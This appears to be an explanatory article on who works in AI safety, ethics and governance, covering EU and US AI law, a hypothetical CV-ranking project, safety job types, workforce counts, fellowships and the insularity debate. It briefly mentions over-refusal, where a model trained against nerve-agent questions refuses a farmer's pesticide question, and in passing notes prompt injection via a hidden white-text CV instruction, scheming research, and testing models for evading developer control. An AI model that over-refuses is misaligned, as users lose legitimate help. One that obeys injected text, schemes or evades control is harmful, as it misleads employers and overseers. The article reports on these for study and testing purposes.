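# Who Works in AI Safety, Ethics and Governance, and Why Engineers and Compliance Staff Clash

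## The three areas of work and the path of an AI project

AI safety, AI ethics and AI governance are three overlapping areas of work on the harm that artificial intelligence can do and on who controls it. People in AI safety try to prevent severe harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, that someone misuses, or that escape human control. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI, often in systems that companies and public bodies already use. AI governance has two meanings. Public AI governance means making, studying and enforcing laws, standards and policy on AI, and the people who do it include regulators in Brussels and think-tank analysts who comment on bills. Organisational AI governance means the rules, reviews and records that an organisation uses to control its own AI, such as the register a bank employee keeps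 of every model the bank runs.

None of these areas requires a licence, so a job title is a poor guide to what someone does. It helps to distinguish a person's role (the task she performs), her occupation (the recognised line of work she belongs to) and her background (her earlier training and experience). For example, a policy analyst at a company might have a doctorate in philosophy and spend most weeks writing questions that test what a model knows about toxins. Her background is in the humanities, her occupation is in governance and her role is in AI safety. Different surveys could correctly count her in different places.

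### The job families

Most people involved in an AI project inside a company are engineers, lawyers, compliance officers, risk managers or auditors. Engineers, who here include data scientists and the machine-learning researchers on product teams, build, train, test and run the system. Lawyers advise the company on what the law requires and on how a court or regulator would probably interpret an unclear rule. Their client is the company, even when they argue for the interests of the people a model scores.

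Compliance officers check that the organisation meets its legal and internal rules, and they want evidence such as a log, a dated test report or a signature. Risk managers estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do, and they record which executive has accepted the risk. Here, "compliance staff" means both groups and privacy staff, but not lawyers. Some companies also have a responsible AI team, which applies ethical principles to the company's own products and can include people from any of these occupations.

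Auditors come in last and check whether the others did what they said. An audit is of little use if the auditor gains from a good result. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law on the largest AI developers, the developer and its auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the findings. The auditor must also have experience working with technical experts in the safety of the kind of models these developers build. This condition may be the hardest to meet, since many of those experts work for the developers.

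### The laws that create the compliance work

The broadest of the laws is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It entered into force in August 2024. Its first eight bans have applied since February 2025, most of its remaining rules since 2 August 2026, and a ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, since 2 December 2026. The main exception is the rules for high-risk systems, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published a single harmonised standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, according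 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and covers any AI system that handles personal data. In the United States, the relevant laws are state laws on frontier models, the largest general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) take effect on 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, 2026), and the Illinois audits start a year later. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,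 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

### A model that ranks CVs

Suppose a company that sells recruitment software to employers in the EU decides to build a model that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the project will eventually involve every job family.

An AI project starts with a proposal. A product manager writes a page or two on what the tool should do and who would buy it, and an engineer estimates the work. If a lawyer points out that the product is high-risk, plans are easiest to change at this stage because nobody has built anything yet. But there is also the least to review, and legal or compliance staff may not hear of the proposal unless the company has a rule that sends proposals to them.

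Data engineers then collect past applications and employers' decisions on them. A privacy lawyer or data protection officer asks what legal ground the company has for reusing the CVs, whether applicants knew about the reuse, and how long the company will keep the CVs. The two sides' aims already conflict at this stage. An engineer who wants to find out whether the model treats ethnic groups differently needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR specially protects and privacy staff learn to keep out of systems. EU law allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to the organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. Someone still has to establish that the processing is strictly necessary and record why.

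In training, machine-learning engineers fit the model to the data. The most important choice is what the model should predict. It could predict whom past employers invited to interview, whom they hired, or who was still in the job after a year. These targets produce different rankings of applicants, and a model that learns to imitate past recruiters will learn their prejudices along with their judgement. The choice of target defines what the company considers a good applicant, but because it looks like a technical setting, an engineer can make it in an afternoon without anyone else noticing its significance.

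Different people do different parts of the testing. Engineers hold back some applications from training and check how well the model ranks them. A responsible AI team, if there is one, compares how often applicants from different groups reach the shortlist. If 30 of every 100 applicants from the majority reach it and 21 of every 100 from a minority do, the minority's rate is 0.7 times the majority's. An engineer can compute that ratio in seconds, but a lawyer has to assess whether it amounts to unlawful discrimination. That depends on whether the employer could justify the criteria behind it, and there may be no firm answer until a court rules. A security tester might hide an instruction in a CV, in white text, to rank that applicant first.

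At legal review, lawyers and compliance staff read the engineers' documentation of the data, tests and known weaknesses. They draft the contract that splits duties between the company and the employers who will use the tool. They also complete or check an impact assessment, which describes whom the system could harm and what the company has done about it. A risk manager enters the remaining risks in a register. If a test the lawyers need is missing, the project goes back to the engineers after the launch date has already been set.

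An executive or a committee then approves the launch, and monitoring begins. Engineers watch for drift, meaning that the applicants or the jobs change until the model no longer fits them. Compliance staff handle complaints, and an internal auditor may check a year later whether the reviews took place as recorded. Updates matter legally as well as technically. A system that is on the market before December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, so an engineer's decision to rebuild the model in 2028 could bring the whole set of duties with it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

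A frontier model goes through stages with the same names, but the work in them differs. A CV ranker has one purpose and can wrong a known group, the applicants, whereas a frontier model has no single purpose, so testers look for dangerous abilities, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An unreleased CV ranker isn't yet ranking anyone, but a frontier model can be dangerous before launch, because staff may use it heavily in their own work and thieves may want to steal it. Under the RAISE Act, in the text that the New York State Senate publishes, a large developer must explain how it reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the two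 agree on another schedule. Safety researchers, outside evaluators and security engineers therefore join the work well before release, alongside the lawyers who prepare the report that the developer must publish by the day of deployment.

### Where the areas run into each other

The same New York law blurs the line between public and organisational governance. A large developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is organisational governance. Once the developer publishes the framework, it has a legal duty to follow it, so the people who draft it are writing something close to regulation. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first failure to follow the framework.

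The border between safety and ethics is more contested, because both sides want the word "safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares two American documents that rely on it. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included independent audits and protection from discrimination. In SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, it meant preventing mass casualties or very large financial damage. A CV ranker that shuts out qualified women would be unsafe by the Blueprint's definition but falls outside the bill's. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets different communities cooperate without agreeing on what it means. That description fits the evidence, but it leaves open whether one meaning is better than another.

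In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but the field often works by narrower ideas. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety mainly concerns disasters from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and reduces their risk.

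They argue that a good concept should explain why the field's standard projects belong together, and that the narrower concepts fail to do this. Research on making models robust, or on reading their inner workings, applies equally to present and future systems and to small and large harms. Models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, and a definition that puts these in separate fields hides the common cause. The Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical work on whether an advanced AI would have reasons to seek power, which has been central to AI safety from early on.

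A good concept should also help to reduce harm, and here the case is weaker. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities, one for each conception. The community built on their own definition ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, so it is almost certain to come out best. Their thought experiment cannot settle the empirical question of whether real funders with a broader label would weigh a biased hiring tool against an engineered pandemic on the merits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do answer the worry that work on catastrophes would suffer. It would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it prevents more harm. They conclude, among other things, that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

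Even the broad definition of AI safety leaves out questions of power and legitimacy, and justice for people whom a system has already wronged, all of which belong to ethics. For example, an applicant who demands to know why the model ranked her 212th, and wants to contest it, may not prevent any future harm. For the question of who does the work, how people use "AI safety" when they hire, fund and choose jobs matters more than what the term ought to mean. They mostly use it in the narrower sense of severe harm and leave bias and privacy to ethics.

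Jobs are harder to classify under these definitions than research projects are. Suppose a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its faults, is trying to make a chatbot produce racist output. Racist output is an ethics topic, but safety teams use the same method to look for weapons instructions, and she may well test for both in the same week. All her work counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception and probably under the Engineering Conception, but only the weapons testing counts under the Catastrophic Conception. Her employer has to put her on either the ethics team or the safety team, and that choice determines whether a headcount of "safety staff" includes her.

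A privacy lawyer who writes AI impact assessments is easier to place by role, because he does organisational governance. But he writes about the harms that concern AI ethics, and his occupation is older than any of the three areas. When he writes an assessment, he may not know whether it will reduce harm or serve justice. If it leads engineers to delete a risky field from the CV data, it reduces harm, and the spirit of the Safety Conception would cover it even though he does no research. It serves justice instead if it only gives applicants a way to challenge their ranking.

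The security engineer who guards model weights is the hardest to place. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief could copy them. She might do identical work to protect a car maker's designs, and her employer has a commercial reason to pay for it. But her role is part of AI safety, because stolen weights could let someone run a dangerous model without its safeguards, and lawmakers in New York and Illinois require large developers to cover the security of unreleased weights in their catastrophic-risk frameworks. She is still a security specialist by background and occupation, and she could do the job well without any opinion about AI.

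## Who works in AI safety

Many AI safety employers want people who already worry about advanced AI, even for some operations jobs, and many of those they hire changed careers because of that worry. They belong to a small community with its own donors, forums and training programmes. But the field has grown fast since 2022, and people outside that community now do some of the work.

### Jobs and employers

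Alignment researchers look for ways to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Evaluators design tests of what a model can do and what it tends to do, and red-teamers look for faults that the tests missed. Research engineers write the software for these experiments. At a small organisation, one person may do several of these jobs.

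Research and engineering are more separate at the frontier companies. In late 2025 MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, and their answers suggested that these companies have two kinds of technical safety job. Researchers try out new ideas, and implementation staff build those ideas into products. Implementation staff must make sure that a change that reduces harmful answers doesn't make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and it then refuses a farmer's question about pesticides. The researcher may still have a good paper, but the implementation engineer can't ship the change. Companies fill the implementation jobs largely from their own engineering staff, so ordinary software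 engineers probably do much of the safety work that reaches the public.

AI security specialists protect model weights and the computers that hold them. On the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, nearly half of the AI-company vacancies have asked for information-security skills, but few training programmes in the field teach them.

Research managers keep other people's projects on track, and they can do this well without being great researchers. MATS employs one who spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team, and another with a doctorate in neuroscience who studied users at Google for 12 years. Operations staff handle pay, contracts and recruitment. Field-builders run fellowships and advise students on careers or donors on grants. Programme managers usually come from inside the community because their job depends on knowing who does what,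 but accountants need no such background. Employers filling senior operations posts tend to find either committed junior candidates or experienced managers with no interest in the cause.

A researcher's employer strongly affects what they can study and publish. AI companies have the newest models and pay the most, but they also control what their staff can make public. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an anonymous former OpenAI employee who recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Most of their comments concerned appearances, and researchers avoided projects that they didn't expect to get approved. This is one person's account of one company, but if it is accurate, lawyers there influenced which research was done long before any launch.

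Universities offer more freedom than companies do but much less money. A computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, according to Transformer, and few departments can afford to train anything close to a frontier model. Non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models, try to combine academic freedom with speed, and most such groups depend on donors. Governments entered the field later. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about 75 people working on safety in 2025, roughly 50 of them in technical roles, and was probably the largest employer in the field outside the companies.

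### Counting the workforce

In 2022 about 300 people worked on technical AI safety research and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

A single person made both estimates. For the 2025 one, the estimator searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looked at their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made an intuitive guess at how many people in each worked on safety. The technical list had 70 entries, most of them with ten people or fewer. (One research group appeared twice, but without the duplicate the total is still about 600.)

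Readers objected that the estimate counted only people at AI safety organisations. This left out people who do the same work under another name, such as academics who study the robustness of models but don't call it AI safety. Chinese institutes were largely missing. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the list showed 10 technical staff at his centre when the true number was nearer 18. Another reader noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and calculated that if the pattern continued, the true number for 2025 was 50% to 100% higher than the estimate. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

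Figures from MATS also suggest an undercount. The fellowship reports that more than 200 of its alumni work at a group of employers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo. The 2025 list has no entry for RAND and shows a total of about 240 safety staff, technical and non-technical, at the other seven. Some of the alumni may do other work or work for employers that MATS doesn't name. Even so, it seems unlikely that a single fellowship supplied most of the safety staff at all these places.

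The non-technical figure has errors in both directions. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, who are regulators, and 30 at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which many people would place in AI ethics. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there belonged in the count. Part of the fivefold rise since 2022 may therefore come from broader criteria for whom to count.

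The growth estimate is also shaky. The estimator's model counts every organisation at its 2025 size from the day it was founded, so it puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. Overstating past headcounts makes growth look slower, so the model's figure of 21% a year for technical staff is probably too low.

Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. The closest thing to an update is a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She worked from a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, so her figure can't show whether the whole field has grown since 2025. All the estimates support a field of somewhere around one or two thousand people, most of them in small groups.

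### Degrees and fellowships

The technical staff come mainly from a few quantitative subjects. Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and politics who studied the field with four colleagues at Princeton, named computer science and engineering, statistics, mathematics, and some philosophy and physics in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. She did not say what share came from each subject. Philosophy mattered more at the beginning. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote about the risk that a machine more capable than people could end human civilisation. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, translated this concern into five research problems that a machine-learning engineer could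 start on, including how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its own success.

No degree leads directly into AI safety, so newcomers usually go through a fellowship, typically about three months of paid research under a mentor. MATS, one such fellowship, took 446 fellows in its first four years. In 2026 it offered fellows $15,000, housing, meals and a $12,000 computing budget.

People can work in AI safety without a doctorate. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. Their most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI.

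Getting into MATS has become much harder since then. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer of 2026, and MATS used a language model to screen them and to score those who passed. On the track for experimental research, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Software engineering was 30% of the technical part, or only about a tenth of the total. The scoring also favoured people already close to the field, because MATS multiplied the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's research experience was distant from the projects on offer. A physicist with perfect marks everywhere would then score 80 out of 100, the same as a much less impressive applicant who had already worked on language models.

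The share of fellows who stay in AI safety is less certain than the usual figure of 80% suggests. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, including 29% who were doing it independently. Independent research can mean relying on a series of short grants, which one respondent had found too stressful to continue. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were, to 90%, if all of them were. The next survey, in 2025, drew 123 replies, and MATS treats its results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer.

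A different method gives a similar figure. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had passed through nine fellowships, including MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Tarbell, which trains journalists. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Using profiles avoids the bias from who chooses to answer a survey, but people who leave the field may also leave the fellowship off their profile. Clay judged quickly and by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and he calls the result directional. He also estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, which people who think these companies create the danger would see as a drawback of the programmes.

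The fellowships may now be training more people than the field can employ. An April 2026 review of the field's hiring needs projected that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate that year, more than three times the number of technical staff in 2025. That projection counts some people more than once, since 21.5% of those in Clay's dataset had done more than one fellowship, and some programmes are short or remote. Even so, the 80% figure seems unlikely to hold for this intake, because it comes from earlier, smaller ones.

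Senior researchers are still scarce, which limits how many juniors anyone can take on. Each can supervise only a few people well, so the managers MATS interviewed hired people who needed almost no supervision. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, they said, every professor calls his students brilliant. They also expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code, but juniors often accept it. MATS trains AI safety researchers, so it has some interest in finding a shortage of them. But the April review reached the same conclusion from a wider set of documents, and a shortage is consistent with employers getting hundreds of applications for a post and still failing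 to fill it.

### The making of a community

In 2022, Ahmed and her colleagues began studying how such a small group had become so influential. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of deciding what is true. The values came largely from effective altruism, a movement started by philosophy students at Oxford and Cambridge to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. Some of its members concluded that people who might live in future centuries matter as much as those alive now and vastly outnumber them. On that view, even slightly reducing the chance of human extinction could do more good than almost anything else, and AI seemed to be one of the more likely causes of extinction.

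They found that four activities turned this belief into a field. The first is community-building online, through career advice and forums. A computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follow the arguments on a forum and choose a job working on AI risk. The second is forecasting. Members put dates and probabilities on events that have never happened, such as the arrival of machines that outperform people at most work, and a near date gives them a reason to hurry. The third is research, with people posting results on a forum without peer review and others quickly building on them. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

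These activities reinforce each other. A forecast makes a career change seem urgent, the new recruit writes a forum post, and the post may win her a prize or a grant. Ahmed also described a shared reading list, much volunteer work, and the community's own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says philanthropists have paid to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the AI safety field.

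The account is convincing on how the community recruits and persuades. It is weaker as a description of everyone who works on AI safety, because Ahmed and her colleagues looked first at the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to causes that effective altruists favoured. Anyone who starts from that fund's grants will find effective altruists, but is much less likely to find an engineer who tests medical software or a professor with a government grant for work on robustness. The fund closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in 2022, and the community carried on with other donors.

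### The charge of insularity

Critics say that this community funds, hires and cites its own members and seldom lets outsiders check its work. The most detailed version of this criticism comes from Transformer, whose own main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the field's largest. Coefficient has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier companies' models, has hired from those companies and from Coefficient, for example. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano. He had worked at OpenAI, later led safety at a US government centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. Such ties mean that a funder, a tester and a developer may know one another socially. They don't show that anyone acted improperly, and the people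 Transformer spoke to generally thought that colleagues handled such conflicts in good faith.

Some researchers criticise AI safety for leaving ideas untested. According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering methods that were already published. Another group compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims, with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when researchers saw more in their animals' behaviour than was there. The group takes the risk of scheming seriously, but worries that a small, overlapping set of authors who expect to find it also interpret most of the evidence.

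In a small pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Navaie puts the upper limit of the true rate at about 28%. The study had one coder and no comparison group. Its replication test is also harsh, because a paper that makes a new claim can hardly cite a replication of it. An outside audit or red-team study before publication is a fairer expectation, but none of the papers cited one. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations in substance.

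Critics also question whose interests the field serves. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI, describes the community as "dynamic, yet insular" and says it developed mainly outside universities. It draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the field's ideas to movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism, that they connect with the eugenics tradition. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is true, and a test for bioweapons knowledge works equally well whoever thought of it. The paper's stronger point is that AI companies wrote their frameworks for catastrophic risk internally, without consulting the communities that AI systems affect, so a small group chose which harms count as catastrophic.

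Defenders reply that they had little choice. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", and people whom the universities ignored had to build their own institutions. Defenders also say that the usual publishing process is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science works poorly anyway. One leading conference condemned reviewers who had ChatGPT do their reviews, and most machine-learning researchers now share papers before any review.

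These are good replies to the complaint about journals, but they don't answer the complaint about outsiders. A team with no ties to the authors could check a result within a week if somebody paid it to. Krueger once asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. One reason they gave, which has nothing to do with speed, was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

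In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) argues that the community is hard to dismiss as insular because its members come from many countries and from fields ranging from computer science to law, and some would lose money if governments restricted AI. The financial point has some force, since people rarely invent dangers when doing so threatens their own income. The geographical point is weaker. Part of his evidence is that effective altruism has chapters all over the world, but people in many countries can still be a fairly closed group if they have all read the same few books. He also counts people who share some of the concerns without calling themselves members, which makes the community look more varied than the one his opponents describe.

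### Newcomers from outside

Many people who have joined the field since 2022 don't fit Ahmed's account. The implementation engineers at frontier companies come from product teams and don't need a view on the long-term future to do their work. Government institutes recruit under civil-service rules, and some posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. A Harvard interpretability researcher told Transformer that safety has become a "super, super hot topic" among students. Even the fellowships draw people from elsewhere. Only 12.4% of Clay's fellows had done another fellowship before.

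The pool of people who study AI risk is wider still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, almost all with at least two years of work on AI risk. Among those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and only 4% at frontier AI companies. These shares don't describe the workforce, because the recruiters looked for people with publications, which favours professors over company engineers. Nearly half of the experts claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue their own goals against human ones, the danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about. Expertise on the community's central worry therefore extends beyond its own organisations. The pool is narrow in other ways, with 79% of the experts in North America or Europe and 68% of them men.

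Ahmed's account still fits the fellowships and many non-profits well, and these train a large share of the people who later move to companies and governments. MATS thanks Coefficient Giving and two other funders concerned with AI risk for funding its operations. Hiring on trusted colleagues' recommendations also favours people the community already knows. A model-risk manager with 15 years at a bank may have spent her career challenging engineers' claims about their own systems, which is close to what the critics say the field lacks. But she has probably never worked with anyone whose recommendation a safety non-profit would recognise.

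## Who works in AI ethics

AI ethics draws on a wider range of disciplines than AI safety does and has no standard training, so two people who call themselves AI ethicists may have studied nothing in common. Ratti's *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* lists philosophy, law, political theory, the social sciences, computer science and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) among the contributing fields. Newcomers have a professional association and the occasional summer school, but not the textbooks and established training available to clinical ethicists, who advise hospitals on hard cases.

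### The jobs

Academic ethicists, who usually come from philosophy or law, work out what people can reasonably demand of AI systems. They ask, for example, whether a rejected job applicant has a right to know why a model ranked her low. Fairness researchers, most of them computer scientists, turn such demands into quantities that engineers can measure.

Choosing how to measure fairness is a moral decision as well as a technical one. The best-known example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, called it discriminatory, arguing that people who would not reoffend should face the same chance of being wrongly labelled high risk whatever their race. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a given score should mean the same likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

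Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk and 10% of those labelled low-risk reoffend. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend overall, the tool must label 80% of the first group high-risk and 20% of the second. Among people who never reoffend, it wrongly labels 64% of the first group high-risk and 10% of the second. The tool therefore passes Northpointe's test and fails ProPublica's. Unless the high-risk label is never wrong, an engineer can equalize these error rates only by letting the same label correspond to different reoffending rates in the two groups. A fairness researcher can prove this, but she needs a moral argument to choose between the tests.

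A responsible AI lead runs a company's ethics work and has to get such choices made before launch. User researchers, who often come from human-computer interaction, watch what people do with the product. With the CV-ranking model, they might find that recruiters never scroll past the first ten names, so the applicant in 11th place loses her chance even if, according to the documentation, a human reviews every candidate.

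Sociologists and scholars of science and technology studies, who examine how technology and society shape each other, study the institution around the system. They might ask why the employer gets 2,000 applications for one job. Most work in universities, but some join engineering projects. *Embedded ethics*, a proposal to place ethicists in teams that build medical AI, would open the role to sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers of science as well as graduates of ethics programmes. They would need to understand the basics of machine learning and of the relevant branch of medicine.

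Civil-society auditors test systems from outside, usually without the company's help. The campaign group Global Witness found a large gap between men and women in who sees job adverts on Facebook. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes two official rulings that followed. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided in February 2025 that Facebook's algorithm delivered the adverts in a discriminatory way, and France's equality regulator agreed that October. An outside auditor can find a disparity like this without seeing any code, but may not be able to tell which part of the system causes it.

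Public-sector ethicists advise government departments, whose systems people often can't avoid. Someone claiming a state benefit can't go to another provider, as a job applicant can go to another employer.

### What employers advertised for

*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) examined what companies wanted from these staff. It used 79 job postings from 2020 to 2022 and interviews with 14 people in such jobs to sort the work into seven occupations, each with its own skills. The emerging roles it identified included user-experience designer. A university that wants to train "AI ethicists" therefore has to decide which of several jobs to train them for.

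The findings are now old, because employers wrote the adverts before the boom in chatbots and before the EU adopted the AI Act. A similar study today would probably find more demand for knowledge of language models and of legal documentation. Job adverts also describe the person an employer hoped to find, not necessarily the one they hired. The interviews are a partial check on that, but 14 people are too small a sample to show much about seven occupations.

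### "Ethics owners" in Silicon Valley

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the people responsible for ethics at many Silicon Valley technology companies and called them "ethics owners". Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020) reports on Metcalf and Moss's presentation of the results. The interviewees had titles such as responsible AI lead, ethical AI practice lead and civil liberties lead, or they headed policy, product or legal teams. Some were engineers who had become interested in the ethics and politics of technology. Others came from law, the social sciences or the humanities.

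Whatever their training, they had to work with colleagues who shared certain beliefs, including meritocracy, the idea that wealth and power go to the most able. An engineer who believes this may see a shortlist with few women and conclude that few women were good enough. The belief also made ethics seem like a matter of individual conscience, which kept the company's own practices out of the discussion.

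Another was that technology can solve every problem, including those it caused. Ethics owners who raised a social harm tended to get a technical fix. Moss objected that many of the most stubborn harms come from products that work as intended. A company could remove all bias from a CV ranker and still leave thousands of applicants unable to get a person to read their applications.

The interviewees' colleagues also trusted the market to sort good ideas from bad ones. Ethics owners therefore argued in commercial terms and often ended up with practices that didn't affect profits. They found it easier to win changes that limited harm than changes that would benefit users, because companies judged their proposals narrowly, by risks and rewards. They also met the attitude that a company can't fix what it can't measure, which is a problem for anyone concerned with dignity, since it is hard to measure.

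Some of them compared notes with their counterparts at other companies at informal, half-secret gatherings. Moss wanted more such meetings, where staff could talk frankly without clearing their words with the press department. The former OpenAI employee who described communications staff closely reviewing safety papers had a similar complaint, so the problem isn't limited to ethics.

When the interviews took place, before 2020, ethics owners had little to appeal to besides conscience and the company's reputation. An ethics owner at a firm that sells hiring software in Europe can now also point to a law, even though its main duties for such software don't apply until December 2027. Colleagues are probably more willing to listen as a result, but the discussion may also narrow to what the law requires.

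### What an AI ethicist needs to know

Cocchiaro, Morley and colleagues (2024), in *Who is an AI Ethicist*, compare AI ethicists with the ethics consultants hospitals call in when, for example, a family and a doctor disagree about ending treatment. They argue that AI ethicists should be experts, and they work out what expertise is needed from the roles an ethicist should have in an organisation. To see what AI ethicists do in practice, they read job adverts and looked at how many Europeans call themselves AI ethicists on LinkedIn.

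*Good discussion paper on the Role and Expertise of AI Ethicists* (Clark, 2024) sets out ten areas of knowledge for AI ethicists. One is moral theory, including non-Western traditions such as Ubuntu and Buddhism. Others include data protection law, how businesses work, the employer's own committees and policies, the beliefs of the people affected, and how to teach. An AI ethicist should also know the statistical measures of fairness and be able to read code, but doesn't need to write it.

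A hospital ethicist needs similar skills, since she doesn't operate on anyone but has to understand what the surgeon proposes. Her setting is different, though. She can usually sit down with the doctor and the patient's family, whereas the people a CV ranker will reject are strangers to the AI ethicist and may never learn that the ranker exists. Her advice also concerns one patient, while an AI ethicist's advice can affect everyone who applies through the software.

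Cocchiaro and colleagues say AI ethicists must be free of conflicts of interest, so that they can speak critically and so that companies can't use them for "ethics washing", which means looking ethical for publicity. It is hard to see how an employee with a salary and perhaps shares could fully meet that condition. They also think AI ethicists could face civil liability and might need insurance against it, as members of other professions do.

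Clark, who discusses the paper on his blog, says the reality is "a mess". He says few of the AI ethicists he has come across understand moral theory deeply, and he complains about activists who push their own politics. He offers no figures, so this is only his impression. But he rightly points out that job adverts miss people who were appointed internally or simply adopted the title.

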